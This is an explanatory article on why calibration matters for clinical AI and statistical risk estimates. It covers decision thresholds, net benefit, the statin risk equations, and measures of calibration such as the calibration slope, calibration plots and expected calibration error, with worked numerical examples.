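# Calibration and the Brier Score as Safety Requirements for Clinical AI Risk Estimates

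## Risk estimates, diagnoses and what calibration means

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a prediction model gives and how often the predicted event happens. It matters in medicine because many software tools, including a growing number built with machine learning, give clinicians a probability and leave them to act on it. Suppose a woman has an ovarian tumour that looks suspicious on ultrasound. A model uses her age, a blood marker and four features of the scan to estimate a 12% risk that the tumour is malignant. Her gynaecologist must decide whether to refer her to a specialist cancer surgeon. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) studied models of this kind in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* and give 10% as a common threshold for referral. The woman's risk is above that threshold, which favours referral, but the gynaecologist also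 considers what the model leaves out, such as the patient's other illnesses and wishes, and the two of them decide together.

All of this assumes that about 12 in every 100 women given a figure of 12% have cancer. If only 6 in 100 do, the same reasoning sends women whose risk is below the threshold to a cancer surgeon.

### Labels and probabilities

Some clinical tools give no probability. IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software interprets photographs of the eye and returns one of two results, either refer the patient to an eye care professional or rescreen in 12 months. Its developers tested it by counting errors. The trial report, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, compared the software's labels with an expert reading centre's grades among 900 people enrolled at primary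 care clinics. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). It therefore gave the wrong label to roughly one in eight patients with more than mild disease, and anyone with the reading centre's grades could identify them.

Allix5, made by Clairity, instead takes a screening mammogram and gives the percentage probability of breast cancer within five years, according to the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The intended-use statement, which Innolitics reproduces in its database of FDA device files, rules out using Allix5 to diagnose cancer or recommend care, or as the sole basis for a decision, so the clinician decides what to do.

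This division of labour changes what an error looks like. Suppose the model gives the woman with the ovarian tumour a 6% risk of cancer, when 12 in 100 women like her have it. Her gynaecologist does not refer her, because 6% is below the 10% threshold for referral. The gynaecologist has applied the threshold correctly, and the software has made no false diagnosis. Even if the tumour turns out to be malignant, that does not refute the estimate, because 6 in 100 women with a correct estimate of 6% also have cancer. The wrong estimate has led to a wrong decision, but the error can be detected only by counting the cancers among many women like her.

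The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support software counted a risk probability for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a regulated device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the January 2026 version drops that statement. It instead lists several risk estimates among the functions for which the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements. One is a prediction of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, for a health care professional to consider. The FDA still oversees software that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours, and software that analyses medical images, as Allix5 does. Where the agency does not enforce the requirements, no FDA reviewer examines the probabilities before clinicians use them. Gonzalez and Newberger warn that risk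 scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

### Ranking patients and getting the number right

The event is the outcome a model predicts, coded 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. It may already be present, like a malignant tumour, or occur in the future, like a heart attack within ten years. Prevalence is the share of patients in a group who have the event. It was 37% in the hospital data Barreñada and colleagues used, from women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven.

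A risk estimate is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a model gives for one patient having or developing the event. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a doctor might explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3. Of 100 people with the same characteristics as the patient, the doctor would expect 30 to have died after five years and 70 to be alive.

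Discrimination and calibration are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the risk estimates match the observed frequency of the event. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk will have the event.

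Eight invented patients show how far apart the two can be.

| Patient | Event | Risk estimate | Same estimate divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| D | 0 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| E | 0 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| F | 1 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| G | 1 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| H | 1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Four patients have the event and four do not, which makes 16 pairs. Patients F, G and H each rank above all four patients without the event, and C ranks above two of them. So 14 of the 16 pairs are ranked correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Dividing every estimate by ten does not change the patients' order, so the AUROC is still 0.875.

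The original estimates add up to 4.0, which matches the four events that occurred. The average estimate is 0.25 among patients A to D, one of whom had the event, and 0.75 among E to H, three of whom did. Eight patients are far too few to establish calibration in practice, but the same arithmetic applies to larger groups. Dividing the estimates by ten reduces their sum to 0.4, a tenth of the number of events. With a decision threshold of 10%, a clinician using the original estimates would act on all eight patients, while one using the divided estimates would act on none and miss all four events.

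Real models show the same thing in milder form. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the 20% treatment threshold then in use, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A buyer who chose by AUROC would have picked the model that selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

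A well-calibrated model also needs good discrimination. A model that gave every woman in the Leuven data a 37% risk would be correct on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for deciding whom to refer.

Several systematic reviews cited by Van Calster and colleagues found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. In a recent review of AI for joint replacement surgery, Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, could confirm a calibration assessment in only 27 of 172 studies (15.7%). That figure is a lower bound, and some of the tools, such as those that identify an implant on an X-ray, have no patient risk to calibrate. Even so, it suggests that this practice has been slow to change.

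### Four levels of calibration

Calibration came to medicine from weather forecasting. Forecasters can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days when they announced a 30% chance of rain. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed what is now called the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. In 1958 the statistician David Cox published a method for testing a set of probabilities against what happened, and researchers who build clinical prediction models later adopted it. Machine learning classifiers often produced scores that ranked cases well but were not probabilities, and from the late 1990s researchers devised ways to convert them into probabilities.

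By then people were using the word calibration for demands of very different strength. In 2016 Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, sorted these into four levels, each of which implies the ones before it:

- Mean calibration: the average risk estimate equals the prevalence in the group.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the estimates are on the whole neither too extreme nor too timid. Two numbers summarise this, a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1.
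- Moderate calibration: among patients with the same risk estimate, the observed frequency of the event equals that estimate. This is the ordinary meaning of the word. In symbols, P(event | estimate = r) = r for every r that the model gives.
- Strong calibration: the observed frequency equals the risk estimate for every combination of predictor values.

A model can have good mean calibration while overestimating risk in one group of patients and underestimating it in another, because the errors can cancel. Weak calibration is harder to achieve on new patients, but a standard logistic regression always achieves it on the data used to fit it, even if the model is misspecified. Van Calster and colleagues showed this by simulating a biomarker with a logarithmic effect on risk and fitting a model without the logarithm. The calibration intercept and slope were still perfect on the fitting data,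 but a flexible calibration curve departed from the diagonal.

If 200 women all receive an estimate of 10% and 20 of them have cancer, the model is moderately calibrated at 10%. But suppose the model uses age as a predictor, and 4 of the 100 younger women and 16 of the 100 older women have cancer. The estimate is then correct for the whole group but too high for the younger women and too low for the older ones. Strong calibration would require it to be correct for each age group as well. Van Calster and colleagues agree that this would be better for a clinician talking to one patient, but they call strong calibration utopian and give four reasons.

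The model's form would have to be exactly right, and nobody knows the true form, if there is one. The fitted coefficients would also have to be free of error, but models fitted to limited data tend to give estimates that are too extreme for new patients. Every curved effect and every interaction between predictors would have to be modelled correctly, which is not achievable once some predictors are continuous. Finally, clinics measure predictors with error, and the error differs between clinics.

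Even if a model had strong calibration, no one could verify it. Van Calster and colleagues simulated only four predictors with three values each, which already gives 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained a single person, so their observed frequency was 0 or 1. Observed frequencies still differed from predicted risks when the model was developed on 10,000 patients and validated on another 10,000. They matched at 10 million. A developer who pursues strong calibration with an ordinary dataset is likely to build a more complicated model that fits noise and predicts worse.

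Moderate calibration is attainable, and Van Calster and colleagues proved that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are never worse on average than treating everybody or treating nobody. Their measure was net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for false positives. Because the model is moderately calibrated, patients whose estimates are at or above the decision threshold have the event at least as often as the threshold requires, so treating them does no net harm. Patients below the threshold have the event less often than that, so not treating them is at least as good as treating them. Weak calibration gives no such assurance, because the estimates can still be badly wrong at the threshold.

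The guarantee is modest. It only compares the model with two crude policies, and a strongly calibrated model could do better than a moderately calibrated one, as happened in the same paper's simulations. It doesn't extend to the 4% and 16% halves of the invented group, for whom a 10% threshold would call for opposite decisions. It also depends on a threshold that reflects the real harms and benefits of acting. Still, it is a reasonable minimum to ask of a tool that influences treatment, and from here on "calibration" means moderate calibration.

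### The risk of one patient

After surgery, the pathologist will report whether the woman with the 12% estimate had cancer, which is recorded as 1 or 0. Neither result can confirm or refute the estimate, because we can observe a patient's outcome but not her risk.

More data would not remove this difficulty, because a risk estimate is the frequency of the event in a group of people who share certain features, and every patient belongs to endlessly many such groups. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. If the model used family history as a seventh predictor, the same woman would join a different group and her risk might become 7% or 20%, though nothing about her had changed. Barreñada and colleagues therefore argue that truly individual risks do not exist. Even a strongly calibrated model would not provide them, because two women with the same values for every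 predictor can still differ in something the model leaves out.

Their experiment shows that models with good average performance can give the same person very different risk estimates. They took 594 ways of building a model for ovarian cancer, varying the method, the handling of the data and the hospital that supplied the training patients. They trained each version on 100 random samples and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 women. With 10,000 training patients per model, the average AUROC was 0.93, yet for a typical woman the middle 95% of her risk estimates spanned 39 percentage points, for example from 5% to 44%. On average, 11% of the models put a woman on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority. When only the random sample varied, the span was 4 percentage points, so larger datasets would not remove most of the disagreement.

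Some of that spread comes from poor models. The AUROC of individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and a few were badly calibrated for the Leuven women, so the experiment does not isolate disagreement among equally good models. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from about a thousand real patients. Still, the results strongly suggest that two reasonably good models can give the same patient very different risks. A calibration check would not reveal this, because both models' estimates can be accurate on average for groups of patients.

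Barreñada and colleagues argue that clinicians are still justified in using such a model if it improves outcomes across a population, provided that they treat its risk estimate as information about people like the patient and discuss it with the patient in those terms.

Calibration depends on both the model and the patients it is used on. University hospitals, for instance, may see more cancer among the women they examine than regional hospitals do. A model that is well calibrated in a university hospital can therefore overestimate risk in a regional one, even if the software is the same.

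## Setting the decision threshold and counting the harm of wrong probabilities

Doctors who refer women with ovarian tumours at a 10% risk of cancer accept up to nine needless referrals for each woman they refer who has cancer. The reasoning behind such thresholds goes back to a 1975 article by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who weighed the harm of treating a patient who does not need treatment against the benefit of treating one who does.

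### From harms to a threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient has the event. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the 1975 derivation by giving a value, or utility, to each of four possible results:

- U₁: the patient has the event and the doctor acts.
- U₂: the patient does not have the event and the doctor acts.
- U₃: the patient has the event and the doctor does not act.
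- U₄: the patient does not have the event and the doctor does not act.

The expected value of acting is pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂, and the expected value of not acting is pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. The benefit of needed action is B = U₁ − U₃, and the harm of needless action is H = U₄ − U₂. Acting is therefore better when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. If finding a cancer does nine times as much good as a needless referral does harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Among ten patients at that risk, one has cancer and nine do not, so the benefit to the one equals the combined harm to the nine. A threshold of 5% accepts 19 needless actions for each needed one, and a threshold of 20% accepts four. Clinicians can choose a threshold without assigning utilities. For example, a clinician who says "I would not do more than five biopsies to find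 one cancer" is using a threshold of 20% (Van Calster and Vickers, 2015, *Calibration of risk prediction models*).

The derivation greatly simplifies clinical practice. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list its assumptions, including that the patient has at most one illness and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists. The derivation also assumes that the doctor chooses without ordering another test. Pauker and Kassirer dropped that restriction in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives one threshold between doing nothing and testing, and a higher one between testing and treating immediately. A risk estimate that guides both choices must be accurate at both thresholds.

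When the risk is of a future event, the threshold depends on how many such events treatment prevents. A statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, prevents only some heart attacks, while anyone who takes it may suffer side effects. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the harm of treatment by the share of events it prevents. If a drug prevents a quarter of events and its side effects are, on average, as bad as one hundredth of an event, the threshold is 0.01/0.25, or 4%. The 1975 formula gives the same answer if B is the benefit left after side effects, 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, because 0.01/(0.01 + 0.24) is also 4%.

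Developers often use a default threshold of 0.5 instead, which treats a missed event and a needless action as equally bad. Others choose the threshold from the data by maximising the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that this gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which is almost never right in medicine, and implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence.

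Suppose a developer lowers the threshold to include one more patient with risk r, in a group with prevalence π. Sensitivity rises in proportion to r/π and specificity falls in proportion to (1 − r)/(1 − π), so the Youden index improves only if r is greater than π. Among the Leuven women, 37% of whom had cancer, maximizing the index would therefore mean not referring a woman with a 30% risk. In a clinic where 5% of women have cancer, it would mean referring a woman with a 6% risk, even though the harms of a missed cancer and a needless referral may be the same in both places.

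### Net benefit in a clinic of 1,000 patients

Once doctors have set a threshold, they can use the same ratio of harm to benefit to score a model. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which does this with net benefit. For a threshold t and N patients,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / N.

Among patients whose estimate is at or above the threshold, those with the event are true positives and those without it are false positives. The factor t/(1 − t) is the threshold expressed as odds, and it equals H/B. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so the harm of nine needless actions offsets the benefit of one needed action.

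In a hypothetical clinic, 1,000 patients have a suspicious finding, and doctors offer a biopsy when the risk of cancer is at least 10%. The patients fall into three groups by true risk, meaning the frequency of cancer in the group: 500 at 4%, 300 at 15% and 200 at 40%. The groups therefore contain 20, 45 and 80 cancers, or 145 in all. The table compares three models with biopsying everyone and biopsying no one.

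| Policy | Biopsies | Cancers found | Needless biopsies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model (4%, 15%, 40%) | 500 | 125 | 375 | 0.083 |
| Every risk halved (2%, 7.5%, 20%) | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0.067 |
| Every risk divided by five (0.8%, 3%, 8%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy everyone | 1,000 | 145 | 855 | 0.050 |
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the calibrated model, the sum is (125 − 375/9)/1,000 = 0.083, equivalent to finding 83 cancers among 1,000 patients with no needless biopsies. Halving the risks moves the 15% group below the threshold, so the clinic misses 45 more cancers and spares 255 patients a needless biopsy. At nine needless biopsies to one missed cancer, the spared biopsies offset only 28 of the 45 additional missed cancers. Dividing the risks by five moves everyone below the threshold. All three models have an AUROC of 0.77.

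Van Calster and Vickers call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of acting on everyone or of acting on no one. The model that divides risks by five is harmful because the clinic would do better to biopsy everyone. The model that halves risks is not, since its net benefit of 0.067 is higher than the 0.050 from biopsying everyone. But 45 people with cancer would go without a biopsy that a calibrated model would have led their doctors to offer. The definition is therefore too lenient to serve alone as a test of safety, and the loss against a calibrated version of the same model matters too. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) proved in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that among all versions of a model that keep its ranking, net benefit is highest exactly when the estimates are calibrated at the threshold.

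### Which errors do harm

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for acting on everyone and another for acting on no one. The next table gives each policy's net benefit at four thresholds in the invented clinic, and adds a model that doubles every risk (8%, 30%, 80%). Patients whose estimated risk equals the threshold have the biopsy.

| Policy | 5% threshold | 10% threshold | 20% threshold | 30% threshold |
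|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| Every risk halved | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Every risk divided by five | 0.074 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every risk doubled | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.031 | −0.036 |
| Biopsy everyone | 0.100 | 0.050 | −0.069 | −0.221 |
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table should be read down the columns because differences in net benefit are not comparable across thresholds (Millard and Flach, 2025, *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*).

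A wrong probability does no harm unless it moves a patient across the decision threshold. Doubling every risk makes no difference at a 10% threshold, because the same 500 patients stay above it. At thresholds below the clinic's prevalence of 14.5%, biopsying everyone is better than biopsying no one, and the reverse is true above it. Dividing every risk by five is harmful at thresholds of 5% and 10%, where biopsying everyone would be better, and doubling every risk is harmful at 30%, where biopsying no one would be better.

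Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in simulations with 500,000 patients each. They distorted perfectly calibrated risks in four ways without changing the ranking, making the estimates too high overall, too low overall, too extreme (small risks too small and large risks too large) or too timid (all risks too close to the prevalence). Every distortion reduced net benefit. Overestimation was harmful at some thresholds above the prevalence, underestimation at some thresholds below it, and overly extreme estimates at some thresholds on both sides of it. Timid estimates were never harmful, because they led to treating nearly everyone at low thresholds and almost no one at high ones, which is close to the simple policies.

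The losses were smaller when the model discriminated well and when the threshold was near the prevalence. A developer cannot count on either condition. Doctors choose a low threshold when a missed event is much worse than a needless action, and that threshold may be far below the prevalence.

Besides simulated errors, Van Calster and Vickers give real examples. NICE Framingham, the British cardiovascular model, overestimated risk enough to be harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher, including the treatment threshold of the time. By this measure, doctors who followed it at those thresholds would have done worse than doctors who treated no one. Only 8.7% of men and 6.6% of women in the study population developed cardiovascular disease.

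*Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models, Sunnybrook and PCPT. Sunnybrook ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but it underestimated risk at thresholds below the prevalence of 40.7% and was harmful over part of that range. PCPT overestimated risk at higher thresholds and was harmful over part of those.

Van Calster and Vickers also built their own model to predict whether lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contained only benign tissue, which surgery would not help. They fitted it to 150 patients in Norway and tested it on 315 in Indiana. Only benign tissue was found in 52% of the Norwegian patients and 27% of the Indiana patients. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the estimates were far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.53. At thresholds up to 15%, the model did worse than assuming that every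 patient had only benign tissue, and between 65% and 90% it did worse than assuming that none did. Correcting the estimates with the calibration curve removed the harm. But they drew that curve from the same 315 patients, so the correction might work less well on new patients.

### Statins and overestimated heart risk

The best-known American case concerns the pooled cohort equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, mainly heart attacks and strokes. They are regression formulas, not machine learning, but doctors use them as they would an AI risk score. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommended statins for people whose estimated risk exceeded 7.5%. As Mishra and colleagues point out, that threshold implies that the benefit of a statin to someone who would have had an event is about 12 times the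 harm to someone who would not.

Researchers built the equations on people they followed from the late 1960s to the early 1990s, and the estimates were too high for later patients. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports that, in a set of pooled research cohorts, the equations overestimated ten-year risk by 22% in White women and by up to 48% in Black men. Among members of the health system Kaiser Permanente Southern California, they overestimated it by 68% and 125%, respectively. After the researchers recalibrated the equations, the average estimates were closer to the observed risk in every group except White women. The C-index, a version of the AUROC for events that happen over time, did not change.

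With a 125% overestimate, a 3.3% risk appears as 7.5%. If the error is the same at every level of risk, doctors who think they are treating 12 people needlessly for each one who needs it are actually treating 29.

The American Heart Association adopted the newer PREVENT equations in its *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*. Their risk estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those from the old equations, according to a pocket version of the guideline in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026). In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) applied both sets of equations to 24,199 participants in a national health survey. The median ten-year risk was 6.0% with the old equations and 2.5% with the new ones. Switching equations while keeping the 7.5% threshold would have removed an estimated 10.4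 million adults from the group taking statins or eligible for them. Two earlier analyses had estimated the reduction at 14 million and 17 million.

The guideline also lowered the thresholds. Its strong recommendation now begins at 5%, which brings back about 7.4 million people and leaves a net reduction of 3.0 million. The reduction was largest among men and Black adults. Diao and colleagues attribute the larger reduction among Black adults to the removal of race from the equations. They warn that it could widen an existing gap in treatment, since Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease more often than White Americans.

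A weaker recommendation, to consider statins, begins at 3%. It also covers people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10%, and it raises the number taking or eligible for statins by 20.8 million. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) summarises a separate analysis that estimated the increase at nearly 25 million. The 30-year criterion accounts for most of the growth in both analyses. Diao and colleagues could not check whether the 30-year estimates were accurate, because the survey has no 30-year outcomes.

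The old equations' error probably did less harm than its size suggests. According to the pocket guideline, randomised trials show that the benefits of statins exceed the harms once ten-year risk reaches about 3%. A person with an old estimate of 7.5% would have a PREVENT estimate of roughly 4%, still above that level. The equations overestimated risk, but the treatment threshold was also too high, so the two errors partly cancelled. Correcting only the equations would have withdrawn statins from millions of people who stood to benefit.

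Some of the apparent overestimation may also come from treatment. A person who starts a statin after the risk assessment is less likely to have a heart attack, so the estimate then looks too high. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* describes a large US cohort in which the old equations overestimated risk overall but were nearly accurate in people who did not take statins, except in the tenth with the highest estimates. PREVENT underestimated risk in the untreated group. The results in untreated people matter because the threshold rule uses the risk a patient would face without the drug.

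However, *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients* reports that patients in the Veterans Affairs health system who were already on statins had a five-year risk only 8% lower than others. Doctors prescribe statins to people at higher risk, so this comparison understates the drug's effect. The old equations overestimated risk for the patients doctors now see, but the studies differ on how much they overestimated it for a person deciding whether to start treatment.

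### When patients and doctors choose different thresholds

No one can say what the right threshold is, so it may seem that none of this can support a safety requirement. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of harm to benefit as typically subjective and different from one clinician or patient to the next. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this in their formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight a patient gives it. For the invented drug with a 4% threshold, a patient who minds side effects twice as much would have an 8% threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues also observe that doctors have made little use of the 1975 model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those doctors actually apply.

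Differences of this kind are a reason to require calibration at more than one threshold. If everyone shared one threshold, the software could give a yes or no, and its estimates would only have to fall on the right side of that threshold. Patients with thresholds of 4% and 8% can both use the same risk estimate if it is accurate at both levels. In the invented clinic, the model that halves risks does as well as the calibrated one at thresholds of 5% and 20%, so a developer who tested it only at those two would overlook the 45 cancers lost at 10%.

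Thresholds usually fall within a limited range. When Van Calster and colleagues prepared their 2024 guidance, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40% for advanced surgery in women assessed with ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model. For statins, Mishra and colleagues use 5% to 10% as the range that affects decisions. A clinical team can agree on such limits in advance even if its members disagree about the best value within them.

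Sometimes capacity, rather than a threshold, determines who has a procedure. If the invented clinic could do only 200 biopsies and offered them to the patients with the highest estimates, it would choose the same 200 people with any model in the table, so errors in the probabilities would not affect who had a biopsy. The errors would still affect what doctors told those patients about their risk and whether managers saw a need for more biopsies.

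Errors outside the agreed range of thresholds matter much less for the decision. If a woman's true risk of ovarian cancer is 70% and the model estimates 90%, every clinician with a threshold between 5% and 40% would recommend advanced surgery either way.

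## Measuring calibration

Once a clinical team has agreed on a range of decision thresholds, it needs to know whether a model's risk estimates are accurate within that range. Researchers test this through external validation, in which they apply the finished model to patients whose data were not used to build it and compare the estimates with the outcomes.

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, was built on data from 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour and joined a study between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 434 (49%) had cancer. ADNEX ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its probabilities were too low.

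### Observed-to-expected ratio, intercept and slope

The simplest check compares two totals. The observed-to-expected ratio is

O:E = (number of events) / (sum of the risk estimates).

The ratio of observed to expected cancers should be 1. The model underestimates risk on average if the ratio is above 1 and overestimates it if the ratio is below 1. The ADNEX estimates for the 894 women add up to about 353 expected cancers, but pathologists found 434, so the ratio is 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29).

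It is tempting to conclude that a displayed risk of 10% really means 12.3%, but the ratio only describes the total. The calibration intercept gives a better idea of the error at a particular estimate. Let p be the model's estimate and q the frequency of the event among patients with that estimate. Researchers fit a logistic regression to the validation patients,

ln(q/(1 − q)) = α + ln(p/(1 − p)),

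and α is the calibration intercept. Its target is 0, positive values mean underestimation and negative values mean overestimation. The equation says that the true odds are the displayed odds multiplied by e^α. For ADNEX, α was 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01), and e^0.81 is about 2.25. A displayed risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 0.25, which is a risk of 20%. The ends of the confidence interval give 17% and 23%.

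The same correction raises 40% to 60% but 99% only to 99.6%. Many women in the study had estimates near 0 or 1, where multiplying the odds hardly changes the probability. The total number of cancers was therefore only 23% higher than expected, even though women with a displayed risk of 10% may have had twice that risk.

The intercept assumes that the odds are wrong by the same factor for everyone. The calibration slope, β, relaxes that assumption:

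ln(q/(1 − q)) = α + β ln(p/(1 − p)).

The target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme. If α is 0 and β is 0.5, patients with a displayed risk of 10% have the event 25% of the time, and patients with a displayed 90% have it 75% of the time. A slope above 1 means that the estimates are too timid. With a slope of 2, a displayed 25% means 10%, and a displayed 75% means 90%. (The supplement to the 2024 preprint of the guidance gives these two meanings the wrong way round, though its main text has them right.)

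Slopes below 1 are common in new patients because of overfitting, the tendency of models to pick up chance patterns in limited data. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its estimates was about right.

An evaluator needs both the calibration slope and the O:E ratio. The ADNEX slope was nearly perfect although the estimates were much too low, and the O:E ratio can be 1 when overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

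Perfect calibration in validation patients is a reason for suspicion. *Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure* reports a model for patients with severe liver disease. The model has a calibration slope of 1.000 and an intercept of 0.000 in the patients used to build it, as expected of a logistic regression, but the paper reports exactly the same values in separate validation patients. This is very unlikely to happen by chance. The most likely explanation is that someone fitted a correction to the validation patients before measuring calibration on them.

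### The calibration plot

A model with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 can still be wrong in particular ranges of risk, because both numbers come from a straight line on the log-odds scale. A calibration plot shows those errors. It has the risk estimate on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The model underestimates risk where its curve is above the diagonal and overestimates risk where the curve is below it.

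The older way to draw the plot is to sort patients by estimate, split them into five or ten groups of equal size and plot one point per group. The plot's shape then depends on the grouping, and patients with quite different estimates may share a group. A smoothed curve avoids these problems by estimating the frequency at each risk from patients with similar estimates. Two common smoothers are loess, which fits many local regressions, and splines, which join curved segments.

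A smoothed curve still needs a confidence band. The manual for the R package CalibrationCurves includes an example that fits a model to 1,000 synthetic patients and checks it on 500 others generated in the same way. For patients with an estimated risk of about 0.6%, the curve gives an observed frequency of 5%, but the confidence band runs from 0 to 18%. A clinician with a 10% threshold could not tell from that plot whether these patients' risk was above or below it.

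The ADNEX curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk across nearly its whole range. Van Calster and colleagues regard the plot as by far the most informative check of calibration and treat the single-number measures as optional. The published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four essential items: the calibration plot, the AUROC, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the risk estimates of patients with and without the event.

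### Expected calibration error and the choice of bins

Developers often want one number to put in a table, and in machine learning that number is usually the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts patients into G groups, or bins, by risk estimate and computes

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |average estimate in group g − observed frequency in group g|,

where n_g is the number of patients in group g and N is the total. The target is 0. ADNEX had an ECE of 0.091 with ten groups of equal size, meaning that the group averages were off by about 9 percentage points.

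The ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between the average estimate and the prevalence. For ADNEX, the average estimate was 39.5% and the prevalence was 48.5%, a gap of 9.0 points. An ECE so close to this minimum means that the estimates were too low in almost every group, as the curve above the diagonal also suggests. The ECE alone does not indicate the direction of the error, because it uses absolute differences.

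The choice of bins can change the ECE substantially. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate the AUROC, eight patients have estimates from 0.15 to 0.90, and four of them have the event. With two groups of four, the average estimate in each group equals the observed frequency (0.25 in one group and 0.75 in the other), so the ECE is 0. The same estimates and outcomes give an ECE of 0.16 with four groups of two, and 0.33 with each patient in a separate group.

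Bins with few patients raise the ECE because chance moves their observed frequencies away from the true risk. Wide bins lower it because overestimates and underestimates cancel inside them, and collecting more data does not fix this. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a risk of 6% and another 500 a risk of 14%, and 50 patients in each group have cancer. A bin from 0 to 20% contains all 1,000 patients, with an average estimate and an observed frequency of 10%, so the ECE is 0. Bins half as wide separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.04. A clinic that trusted the ECE of 0 and used a 10% threshold would biopsy one group and not the other, although both have the same risk.

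Evaluators also have to choose the bin boundaries. Bins of equal width work poorly for rare events, because nearly all patients with a risk of only a few percent fall into the lowest bin. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), bins with equal numbers of patients give a less biased result, though some researchers find that these too can rank models inconsistently. The choice of bins can also affect the ECE when estimates cluster at a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2, a language model, on a general knowledge test changed by up to about 13% of its value when the number of bins went from 10 to 20. The model mostly gave confidences of 90, 95 or 100, so a small change in the bin boundaries moved many answers at once. A clinical tool that rounds its estimates could have the same problem.

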